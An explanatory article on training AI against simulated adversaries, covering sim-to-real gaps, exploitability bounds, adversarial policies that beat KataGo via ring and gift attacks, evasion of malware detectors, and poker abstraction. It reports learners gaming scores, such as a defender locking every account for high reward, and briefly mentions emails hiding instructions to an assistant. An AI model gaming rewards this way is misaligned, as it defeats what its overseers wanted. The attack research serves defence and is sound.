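# Training AI against simulated adversaries: why results depend on modelling assumptions, and what reduces the dependence

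## Why adversaries are simulated, and how a wrong assumption does damage

Some AI systems have to act against an opponent, or adversary, whose aims conflict with the system's and who can choose how to behave in response to it. A network defence program tries to keep an intruder away from a server, a patrol planner sends rangers where poachers are likely to set snares, an autonomous aircraft manoeuvres against an enemy one, and a language-model assistant reads emails in which a fraudster may have hidden instructions. Developers seldom have enough records of real opponents to train on, so they write a simulator, a program that imitates the real setting and generates the data or experience the system learns from. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, call the output of each run a simulation trace and use these traces as training data.

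Every simulator rests on modelling assumptions, which are anything it fixes about the world, the sensors, the opponent or the scoring that could be different in reality. This is a long-standing problem in robotics. A robot trained in a simulator that leaves out friction or sensor delay, two of Liu and David's examples, can perform badly in the real world, and engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the sim-to-real gap. Unlike friction, an opponent looks for weaknesses to exploit, and it gains most from the actions that the simulator omits.

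### Why records of real opponents are scarce

Malicious examples are scarce partly because attacks are rare. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) considers a company that sells access to a large language model and wants to catch customers who abuse it. If one transaction in 10,000 is malicious, the company must scan 10 million transactions to collect 1,000 malicious examples. That rate is at the bottom of Lee's plausible range of 0.01% to 5%, and at the top 20,000 transactions would be enough. Someone also has to label which transactions were attacks, and Lee knows of no public dataset with such labels. Providers have good reasons not to publish one, because it would reveal how much abuse they missed, create legal and regulatory exposure, and show attackers which behaviour detectors catch.

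Incident records that organisations do share are often of little use for training. *PHANTOM* (2025), which proposes a way to generate synthetic attack data, describes them as typically anonymised, incomplete or without reliable labels, since analysts often cannot be sure what a novel attack was. Military data have the same defects and are harder to obtain. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues) lists restricted access, uncertain and incomplete records, and a general lack of historical threat data. Sometimes researchers get no real data at all. In the National Academies' workshop record *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Una-May O'Reilly of MIT recalls a project on tax avoidance whose team was surprised to learn it would receive none. The team wrote software that encoded the tax law, added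 a model of how auditors work, and studied avoidance in that simulation.

Staging attacks to fill the gap is rarely an option. *PHANTOM* points out that researchers cannot ethically attack a network that people depend on. Nack and Bastian (2024), in *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques*, add the danger to operators and equipment in fields such as aerospace. A system that learns by trial and error is especially unsuited to a live network, because it has to make mistakes to learn.

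Better access would fix most of this, but opponents would still change. Heslinga and colleagues note that the appearance of military targets shifts with technology and doctrine, so even a large dataset may not represent the next mission. In computer security, attackers can change in direct response to the defence. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech described to the National Academies workshop how an attacker can send test packets to a detector, note which ones get through, infer what accepted traffic looks like, and add noise to an attack until it looks the same. Records from before the detector went into service, though accurate, don't show this behaviour because attackers had no reason for it yet.

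### What a simulator has to supply

Anyone building a simulator for such a task must decide how the world changes, what the system senses, how the opponent acts and how success is scored. The most detailed account of these choices comes from network defence, in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 practitioners from universities, industry and government. Its examples show how a simplification that looks harmless affects the trained defender's behaviour.

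A simulated network consists of computers, the links between them and the ordinary people who use them. If the users are left out, the defender may learn to stop intruders by methods that also stop everyone's work. Many simulators also simplify timing by making attackers, users and defenders take turns, whereas on a real network they all act at once. Some consequences of an attack are hard to simulate at all. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025), on the experience of the vehicle maker Scania, reports that synthetic attack messages for a vehicle's internal network could match the proportion of attack messages in a real dataset, but that nobody could tell from them what the attack would have done to the vehicle.

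The workshop's participants complained that simulated sensing includes "magic" observations. A simulator records whether each machine is compromised, and passing that record to the defender is very convenient, but no monitoring tool on a real network could reliably supply it. Such an observation is one form of simulator artefact, a regularity that exists only because of how the simulator was built and that a learner can come to rely on. Learners find these artefacts readily. Heslinga and colleagues make the same point about image recognition, where models pick up shortcuts that typically do not carry over to data from another source.

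Hicks and colleagues describe the standard set-up as one defender against one or more attackers with fixed strategies. They warn that simplistic, predictable or overt attackers produce brittle defenders.

Scoring turns the goal of training into numbers, for instance −2 when an intruder takes over a machine, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for leaving things alone. A careless scheme can treat an office laptop and an operational server as equally important. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, give the example of a defender that locks every account on the network, which can earn a high score but is worthless. Scores also depend on the labels used to calculate them. Lee trained a detector of abusive sessions on simulated data and measured it by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The detector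 scored 0.993 against the true labels, which exist because the simulator generated the sessions, but only 0.313 against the delayed and noisy labels that a real trust-and-safety team would have. Lee interprets this to mean that the detector is more accurate than the noisy labels, and within the simulation that must be right. A team with only real labels could not tell this detector from a bad one.

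Nack and Bastian found no established metric or benchmark for how well training in a cyber simulator carries over to reality. So a developer in this field may know that the sim-to-real gap exists but be unable to measure it.

### Policies, best responses and exploitability

Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes something, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward; then it does so again, many thousands or millions of times, while training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. The product is a policy: the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes. How good a policy is depends on where it acts and against whom, and it helps to write this out:

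V(policy, world, opponent), or V(π, w, o) for short,

is the total reward that policy π earns on average in world w against opponent o. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size, where the discount γ is a number a little below 1.

A simulator replaces the real world w and the real opponent o with stand-ins w′ and o′. Training raises V(π, w′, o′), but the user of the system gets V(π, w, o).

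The best response to a fixed opponent is the policy that does best against that opponent, and it is comparatively easy to find. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, observes that fixing the opponent's policy reduces a game between several players to an ordinary decision problem with fixed rules. The opponent becomes part of the environment. Hicks and colleagues say the same of network defence, where the environment is everything except the defender, including the attacker. Standard learning methods are good at such problems, which is why agents do so well against scripted attackers, but the training does not reward them for doing well against any other opponent.

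To judge a policy against an opponent of unknown habits, take the opponent that hurts it most. The policy's worst-case value is the smallest V(π, w, o) over all opponents o. Some loss may be unavoidable, so the fair comparison is with the policy whose worst case is best:

exploitability of π = (best worst-case value that any policy achieves) − (worst-case value of π).

Exploitability is zero for a policy that no opponent can take advantage of. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the word for the worst-case performance, without the subtraction. Computing it exactly, they note, means going through every possible course of the game, which is infeasible in large games, so they train a second agent to be an approximate best response and measure how much it wins.

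*Beyond Reasoning* applied this kind of test to Solly, its Liar's Poker program, which learned by self-play (playing against copies of itself). Agents trained to beat a frozen early version of Solly won about 1.0 unit on average, compared with about 0.25 against more advanced versions. This is good evidence that Solly improved, but weaker evidence of how much weakness remained. An approximate best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might have won more.

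### How far a small error can carry

When no agent is adapting to another and the simulator is only slightly inaccurate, a standard result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong the simulator can be about a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002). *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) includes the version for rewards of any size.

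Take a simulator that has the rewards right, with every reward between 0 and R. For each situation and action it gives probabilities for what happens next. Add up the absolute differences between those probabilities and the real ones, and let ε be the largest total found anywhere. Then, for every policy, the value in the simulator and the value in reality differ by at most

γεR / (2(1−γ)²).

The bound is the product of three factors. The first is the probability of landing in the wrong place at each step, which is at most ε/2 because adding up absolute differences counts any misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. The second is the loss from being in the wrong place, which is at most all the reward still to come, R/(1−γ), multiplied by γ for one step of discounting. The third is the discounted number of steps, 1/(1−γ), since the mistake can recur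 at every step.

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an error of ε = 0.01 in the transition probabilities, the bound on the error in value is 49.5, almost half the maximum possible value of 100. The bound is this large because 1−γ is squared in the denominator. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the damage from wrong transition probabilities grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. At γ = 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of 0.45 out of a possible 10, or less than a twentieth. Reward errors do less damage because they add up without compounding. If every reward is wrong by 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the value shifts by at most 1.

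Lobel and Parr show that the exact worst-case error for these numbers is about 33.1, below the bound of 49.5, because the usual proof lets the same probability be misplaced repeatedly. Their example reaches this worst case. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 100. In the model, it has a 0.005 probability at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward, and the value is about 66.9. An error of 0.005 in the transition probability therefore changes the value by about a third of the scale. Developers usually also use the simulator to choose a policy, picking the one that performs best in it. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the error in value, because the model's values may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

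Another problem is that ε is the largest error anywhere, whereas developers who fit a simulator to data normally minimise the average error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that the average is the wrong target because reinforcement learning is a powerful optimiser and will find whichever inaccuracy yields an artificially high score. A model may be 99% accurate on average but fail on one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. The researchers instead train the simulator against a policy that searches for the largest gap between simulated and real value. On continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method requires collecting more data from the real setting wherever the gap looks large, which is feasible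 when simulating a robot arm but much less so when simulating a burglar.

Because the opponent is part of the environment, the transition probabilities change when it adapts, usually by much more than a hundredth. If the opponent's move decides what happens next, replacing an opponent that always goes left with one that always goes right moves all the probability, and ε is 2, its largest possible value. Lobel and Parr's exact formula then allows an error of 99 out of 100, since only the first step's reward is unaffected. A capable opponent also tries to bring about the lemma's worst case, which would take a run of bad luck if the error were only a careless model of friction.

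### Two sites and one guard

A small example shows how this plays out. Two sites need protection, A worth 10 and B worth 6, and there is one guard, who covers A with probability p and B otherwise. An attacker strikes A with probability q and B otherwise. A strike on the covered site fails; a strike on the other costs the defender that site's value. The expected loss is

10q(1−p) + 6(1−q)p.

The simulator's designer assumes an attacker with q = 0.9, perhaps based on a few old incidents. The loss is then 9 − 8.4p, which is smallest at p = 1. A learner trained in this simulator will therefore guard A every time, with a loss of 0.6.

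Suppose the real attacker has been watching. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) sets out the usual assumption in this field: the attacker learns from surveillance how often the guard covers each site and chooses the best response, but has to plan before the guard chooses a site for that day. If the guard is always at A, the attacker goes to B, and the loss is 6, ten times the loss predicted in simulation. The guard can do better by covering A with probability p = 0.625, which makes the attacker indifferent between the sites. The average loss is then 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 from a strike on A and 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 from a strike on B, so it is the same against any attacker, watching or not. Any other p gives a higher worst-case loss.

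| Guard's policy | Loss if the attacker strikes A nine times in ten | Loss if the attacker has watched | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (p = 1) | 0.6 | 6 | 2.25 |
| A with probability 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Always B (p = 0) | 9 | 10 | 6.25 |

The learned policy is also unstable. Raising p reduces the loss when q is above 0.375 and increases it when q is below, so the best response jumps between always guarding A and always guarding B at that point. A designer who sets q at 0.38 gets a guard who is always at A, while setting it at 0.37 produces one who is always at B. The choice makes little difference to reward in the simulator, where at q = 0.38 always guarding A loses 3.72 and the mixture loses 3.75. But against an attacker who watches the guard, always guarding A loses 2.25 more than the mixture, and always guarding B loses 6.25 more. A learning curve would not show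 the instability or these extra losses.

If the attacker really does strike A nine times in ten and never learns, always guarding A is better than playing the mixture, which loses an average of 3.15 more per strike. *The Mysteries of Security Games* acknowledges that many attackers do little surveillance, and that some could not see the defence if they tried, as with plainclothes police. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) models this uncertainty by giving the attacker some probability of observing the defender's strategy. If we do the same here, with an attacker who otherwise strikes A nine times in ten, always guarding A remains better until that probability exceeds 7 in 12. That threshold is high, and it depends on trusting the 0.9. A defender who trusts neither number might use minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible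 result across all models thought plausible.

### A wrong world, a wrong opponent, and an opponent who responds

The guard can go wrong in three ways that call for different cures.

A strategy that is unexploitable in the simulator is not protected against errors in the simulator's facts. If site B is really worth 9, a strike on B against the mixture of 0.625 causes an average loss of 5.63, while the right mixture would have held the loss to 4.74. McFadden and colleagues measured an error of this kind in MiniCAGE, a simulated office network of 13 machines in which a defender tries to keep an intruder from a critical server. Scores are negative and zero is perfect. Defenders trained to move first in each turn scored −17.2, but when the experimenters changed only the order of moves, so that the attacker went first, the same defenders scored −72.7. Defenders trained with the attacker moving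 first were affected much less by the reverse change, dropping from −15.8 to −21.0. Nobody could have told from the two training scores which defender was the fragile one. Training with the order of moves drawn at random improved the −72.7 to −28.4. This is a very small-scale form of domain randomisation, which means training across many versions of the simulator with its uncertain settings varied at random.

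A simulator can also model the world correctly but the opponent incorrectly. Suppose the real attacker strikes A only three times in ten, out of habit rather than to outwit the defender. Always guarding A then loses 4.2, not the 0.6 the simulator predicted, while always guarding B would lose 3. A few dozen accurate observations of the attacker would correct the error.

A mostly wrong model of the attacker can still be good enough for training if it is right about what attackers cannot do. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University gave the National Academies workshop an example involving detectors of malicious PDF files. His team hardened the detectors by adversarial training, which adds attacks found against a system to its training data so that it learns to withstand them. The attacks came from a crude model in which the attacker could alter any of the file's measured features at will,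 whether or not a working file could have them. The team then tested the detectors against EvadeML, a program that edits actual files until they escape detection. One detector, PDFRate, became nearly 100% robust to EvadeML, though it did worse on ordinary files, while another, Hidost, reached only about 70%. When the team barred the simulated attacker from altering the few features that cannot change if a file is to stay malicious, 7 out of roughly 1,000 in Hidost's case, Hidost's robustness rose to 100%.

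In the remaining case, the opponent changes in response to the guard. No single value of q is correct here, because q depends on p. The attacker strikes A when the guard neglects A and B when the guard neglects B. Observing last year's attacks more carefully only gives a better estimate of how attackers responded to last year's guard. Letting both sides learn in the simulator addresses this directly but makes training less stable. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) trained a simulated attacker and defender against each other. Each faced a different opponent after every update, and their policies sometimes converged and sometimes cycled. The policies that converged were random, like the guard's mixture, although fixed rules had been effective against opponents that did not adapt.

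Much of the security literature leaves this case out. McFadden and colleagues judged that 23 of the 66 papers they reviewed failed to deal with change over time in the task, most commonly by assuming that the other actors would keep behaving as before. Vorobeychik's team tested what happens when the attacker changes, using a new attack that exploited a bug in how one implementation of PDFRate reads files. The attack defeated the detector trained on EvadeML, the realistic attack, but failed against the one trained on the crude model with the unchangeable features held fixed.

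## Go programs that beat champions and lose to simple tricks

Go has almost none of the modelling problems described so far. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. The rules are short and complete, both players see everything, and the score follows from the final position. A program that practises on a computer therefore practises in the real setting, so w′ and w are the same and only the model of the opponent can be wrong.

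Programs also play Go far better than people do. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, is stronger still. Yet KataGo loses to strategies so poor that human amateurs beat them easily.

### How self-play works and what it misses

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training repeats four steps.

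1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which looks ahead through likely moves and replies and uses the network's outputs to decide which lines to follow further. The number of "visits" measures how much searching goes into each move.
2. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would, so training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.
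3. When the game is over, training shifts the network's estimates of the chance of winning towards the actual result.
4. The updated network plays the next batch of games.

Self-play ought to remove weaknesses. If some trick beats the current network, a copy that finds it wins more games, and the opposing copy has to learn to counter it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each policy in such a pair has zero exploitability.

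One idealised form is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who responds only to the opponent's latest choice cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever. If both players respond to the average instead, the frequencies of the three choices approach one third each, and no opponent can exploit that mix.

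The proof assumes an exact best response in every round, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for a program to compute one. A real program tries moves close to the ones it already prefers, against a copy of itself with the same preferences. Suppose its network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as impossible to capture. Neither copy will then attack or defend such a group, so the group survives and the game enters the training data as further evidence that such groups are safe. And if neither copy would steer towards such a position, very few training games could reveal the error.

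Before the attacks on KataGo, it was reasonable to argue that this would not matter much at the top level. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors loops would then occur among beginners but disappear among experts.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

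Wang and colleagues tested this by training an adversary, known as an adversarial policy, solely to beat one version of KataGo, the strongest network available in 2022. The adversary played against a frozen copy of that version, the victim, and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it predicted the victim's replies by running the victim's network. The attackers could run that network on any position but could not read its weights.

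An adversary that starts from random play loses every game to a strong opponent and learns little from losing. The researchers therefore first trained it against early versions of KataGo, whose whole training history is public. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary arranged the board so that KataGo passed while the scoring rules for computer Go still gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

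The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program. The new adversary needed far more training, about 14% of KataGo's own, and it found a weakness in the play itself. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers estimate is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

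These figures give a lower bound on exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, an unexploitable program wins at least half its games against anyone. KataGo at 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games against this adversary, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. The amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the adversary, so the loop exists even though KataGo is much stronger than human champions. A copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero was also vulnerable. Timbers and colleagues, working at the same time, trained an attacker that won 65% of games against it when it searched 800 positions per move.

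### The ring

Two rules of Go are enough to understand the trick. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the attacker would have to fill both and can place only one stone at a time.

The adversary starts with a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring. For many moves KataGo could still save its stones, for example by capturing the small group in the middle. A human player would do so, but KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

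The cause may be double counting. In a discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a commenter who had experimented with several Go networks suggested that they count a group's eyes by passing partial counts along its stones. In a ring of stones, a partial count can travel round and be added again. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in ordinary games, so a network that overcounts the ring's eyes would rate it as completely safe.

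Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, and with its search still predicting KataGo's replies, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an opponent this weak should win no games.

People applied the trick to other programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, including one in which the program began with nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

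### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, which began in December 2022. They started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides from there, so its training data now included the outcomes of these attacks. By May 2023, the old adversary won 0 of 50 games against the new network playing at only 32 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences.

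One of these was an arms race between a defender and an adversary. In each of nine rounds, the researchers first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength. They then trained the adversary against the frozen defender until the adversary won most games or used up its computing budget.

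The remaining defence was to change the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this led it to learn to judge groups by a local rule that failed on large ones. A vision transformer can directly relate any two points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision-transformer Go program from scratch, using only self-play games. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

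The table shows the share of games the attackers won. The May 2023 figures come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | Old attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
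| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The old attack used on the nine-round defender is the one it had just trained against, while the one used on the transformer is the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer.

A developer who tested only against the old attacks would have concluded that adversarial training had solved the problem. But the December 2023 network had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May network, and a retrained adversary still beat it in most games at 4,096 visits, far above the 64 or so at which it already plays better than any human. The transformer's result also counts against the idea that convolution causes the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues leave open that a much deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* found that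 a network combining convolution with a transformer defends better against the original ring adversary than a purely convolutional one. But that comparison used an existing attack, and every defence in the table did well against existing attacks.

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve a ring. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to recapture one, but can't because the rules of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Losing the stones brings the adversary's dead group back to life. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, after being trained with 6% as much computing power as the victim.

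In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then retrained their adversary again, and it used a bigger ring to win 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network.

### Why the cure did not spread

To people, these ring attacks are all the same trick, and each version is about equally easy to answer, but the network's defence against one version does not reliably carry over to another. The adversary from the ninth round tends to make a very small group in the middle, while another that Tseng and colleagues trained makes a long, stretched ring and leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture.

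Wu gave an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of its work. Rings differ in size, in the number and size of their eyes, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many empty points each group still touches. These features combine to produce an enormous number of different fights. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play generates them constantly. It hardly ever produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not transfer well enough to rings.

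The way adversaries learn makes this worse. Once an adversary has found one winning version of the ring, it gains little by trying others, so it settles somewhat arbitrarily on that version and plays it repeatedly. The defender then trains on thousands of nearly identical games and learns to counter them, but its other weaknesses remain.

Even a single version of the trick takes many steps to learn. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu described following about 22 successive KataGo networks after the ring positions entered training. The networks first learned the most basic facts about rings, and began to find the right move when the ring had a larger eye only near the end. A network can learn such a move only after it can evaluate the positions the move leads to, so the networks had to learn the sequence step by step, starting from the end.

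The gift attack seems to come from a related problem. Wu notes that the rule against repeating positions makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and that the same arrangement of stones turns up fairly often in normal games, where the gift does no harm. When Wu changed the rule, the network's estimates for these positions did not change. The network had learned a pattern that holds in nearly all positions, and the adversary exploited an exception.

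The variety of the simulated attacks seems to have mattered more than how well each one worked, as with the PDF detectors in the previous section.

### What the defences achieved

Adversarial training did make KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more computing power per percentage point of win rate against the hardened networks than against the original. They think it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, finding an attack could take an impractical amount of computing power.

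Tests of the nine-round defender give this some support. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against it, starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. The new adversary rediscovered the attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. The original adversary, by contrast, had progressed quickly from beating the undefended KataGo at low search to beating it at high search. The adversary from the ninth round did much better at high search, but it had inherited the training from all earlier rounds and used 26% as much computing power as the defender.

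More search helps every program in these tests. It works best against the gift attack, which is only two or three moves deep, so a modest search can reach the point where the damage appears. But a ring can be lost many moves before the capture, and if the network also misjudges the positions in between, the search receives wrong values at every depth before the capture. Search also takes time on every move of every game, while an attacker has to train only once.

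Hardened programs are also harder for people to beat. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, records more than 20 failed attempts before Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using the version of the ring attack that Tseng and colleagues had trained against that network. The gift attack worked by hand only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. But the bigger ring, which the adversary had developed against the May 2024 network, was easier for a human to use. Pelrine beat the December network with it at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

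All the trained adversaries could play unlimited practice games against an exact copy of a defender that never changed, an advantage many real attackers lack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker searches for an exploit. Restricting access to the program is less promising by itself, because attackers can practise on an open program and use what they learn against a closed one, as the wins against FineArt show.

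In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that if researchers could produce many different attacks with little computing power, training on all of them might eventually be a sufficient defence.

### Training against many opponents

Population training replaces the single opponent with a collection of opponents. Policy-space response oracles, a method that Tseng and colleagues recommend trying, plays the policies it has trained so far against one another and uses the results to calculate the mixture that is hardest to exploit within the collection. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection and starts again. Later policies therefore have to deal with any trick the new policy used to win. But a dedicated adversary needed about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor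 to learn the ring attack, and a population method might need a similar amount for every serious weakness.

A collection also protects only against the kinds of opponent it covers. *PoolFlip* (2025) used this method to train defenders in a simulated security game and then changed the timing of the attacks. The defenders did best when the new timing was a multiple of the one they had trained on. Defenders trained against one opponent after another, without keeping a collection, did less well and appeared to overfit to particular opponents.

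Adding more attackers does not guarantee variety, because they may all settle on the same trick. *GPT-Red* (2026) observed this collapse in attackers trained by self-play against language models, and found that setting each attacker against several defenders made the attacks more diverse.

Another approach is to make the search look for varied weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a program that searches for situations in which a trained agent plays badly. It was tested on TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores a difficult starting situation for each cell. It repeatedly makes a small change to a stored situation and measures how much worse TiZero does from there than a reference policy would. If the shortfall is larger than before, the new situation replaces the old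 one. Because every cell keeps its own entry, the search cannot stop at the first weakness it finds. One of the weaknesses it found involved offside.

A similar search for Go could build its cells from Wu's list of features, such as the size of the ring and the state of the group inside, and look for a weakness in each combination. Samvelyan's training method, MAESTRO, applies a related idea to learning. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a list of the settings in which the learner falls furthest short, then trains the learner on the worst pairs of opponent and setting. Samvelyan tested it on laser tag and car racing, both much smaller problems than Go.

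### Go programs in 2026

The strongest programs have changed a lot since these attacks. On July 29, 2026, KataGo's training website announced the first release to support transformer networks, and KataGo's highest-rated network is now a transformer. KataGo still trains by self-play, with some help from people. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed a member of an online computer Go community that still collects positions KataGo misreads so that it can train on them.

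In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap in each game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin won the deciding game by avoiding complicated fights and securing territory, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move. Shin relied on ordinary good play and a head start, whereas Pelrine's ring attack had worked even when the program received a nine-stone handicap.

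The May 2024 network appears to be the most recent one with published results against a newly trained adversary, so we don't know whether the 2026 networks would lose to one. They have trained on several more years of ring positions, which should stop the known versions of the attack. The switch to transformers is less reassuring, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

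## Poker programs: simplified games and safe adaptation to an opponent

Poker's rules are as short and complete as those of Go, but players keep some of their cards secret, which makes good play much harder to compute. The right reply to a large bet depends on which hands the opponent would bet that way, and the opponent's choice depends on the replies they expect. Most research uses two-player Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and in each of four betting rounds a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. The game has about 10¹⁴ decision points in the limit version, which fixes the size of each bet, and more than 10¹⁶⁰ in the no-limit version, where a player can bet any number of chips.

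For years nobody could solve either version directly, so researchers designed a smaller game that resembled poker, solved it, and used the solution to play the full game. The smaller game is a simulator in the sense used so far, except that its designers knew the true rules and deliberately departed from them.

### Shrinking the game

Card abstraction sorts hands into groups and treats all hands in a group as identical. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, divided the starting hands into five equal groups by a measure of strength, then split each group into five after each new deal of shared cards. This reduced limit hold'em from 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states to 6.45 billion, but the program has to play all hands in a group the same way.

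Bet abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, often a bet equal to the pot and a bet of all remaining chips. Real opponents bet other amounts, which the program has to translate into the nearest allowed size. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an opponent who bets five chips when the pot holds four. The program treats this as a bet of four and works with the wrong pot size from then on. An opponent can choose bet sizes to cause this error deliberately.

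Programs usually solved the smaller game by counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. At each decision, the program keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and chooses actions in proportion to those totals. As in fictitious play, its average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, but only of the smaller game.

### Why a finer model can be worse

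In early computer poker competitions, the team that solved the largest abstraction (simplified version of the game) generally won. This supported the intuitive assumption that a less simplified game should yield a stronger program. Waugh and colleagues tested the assumption in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with two kings, two queens and two jacks, in which each player gets one private card and there is one shared card. Leduc is small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and they measured it in millibets (thousandths of a basic bet) per hand.

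| Private cards the player can tell apart | Private cards the simulated opponent can tell apart | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| King from the rest | King from the rest | 272.2 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 359.9 |
| None | Full game | 219.3 |
| King from the rest | Full game | 69.0 |
| All three ranks | Full game | 55.2 |

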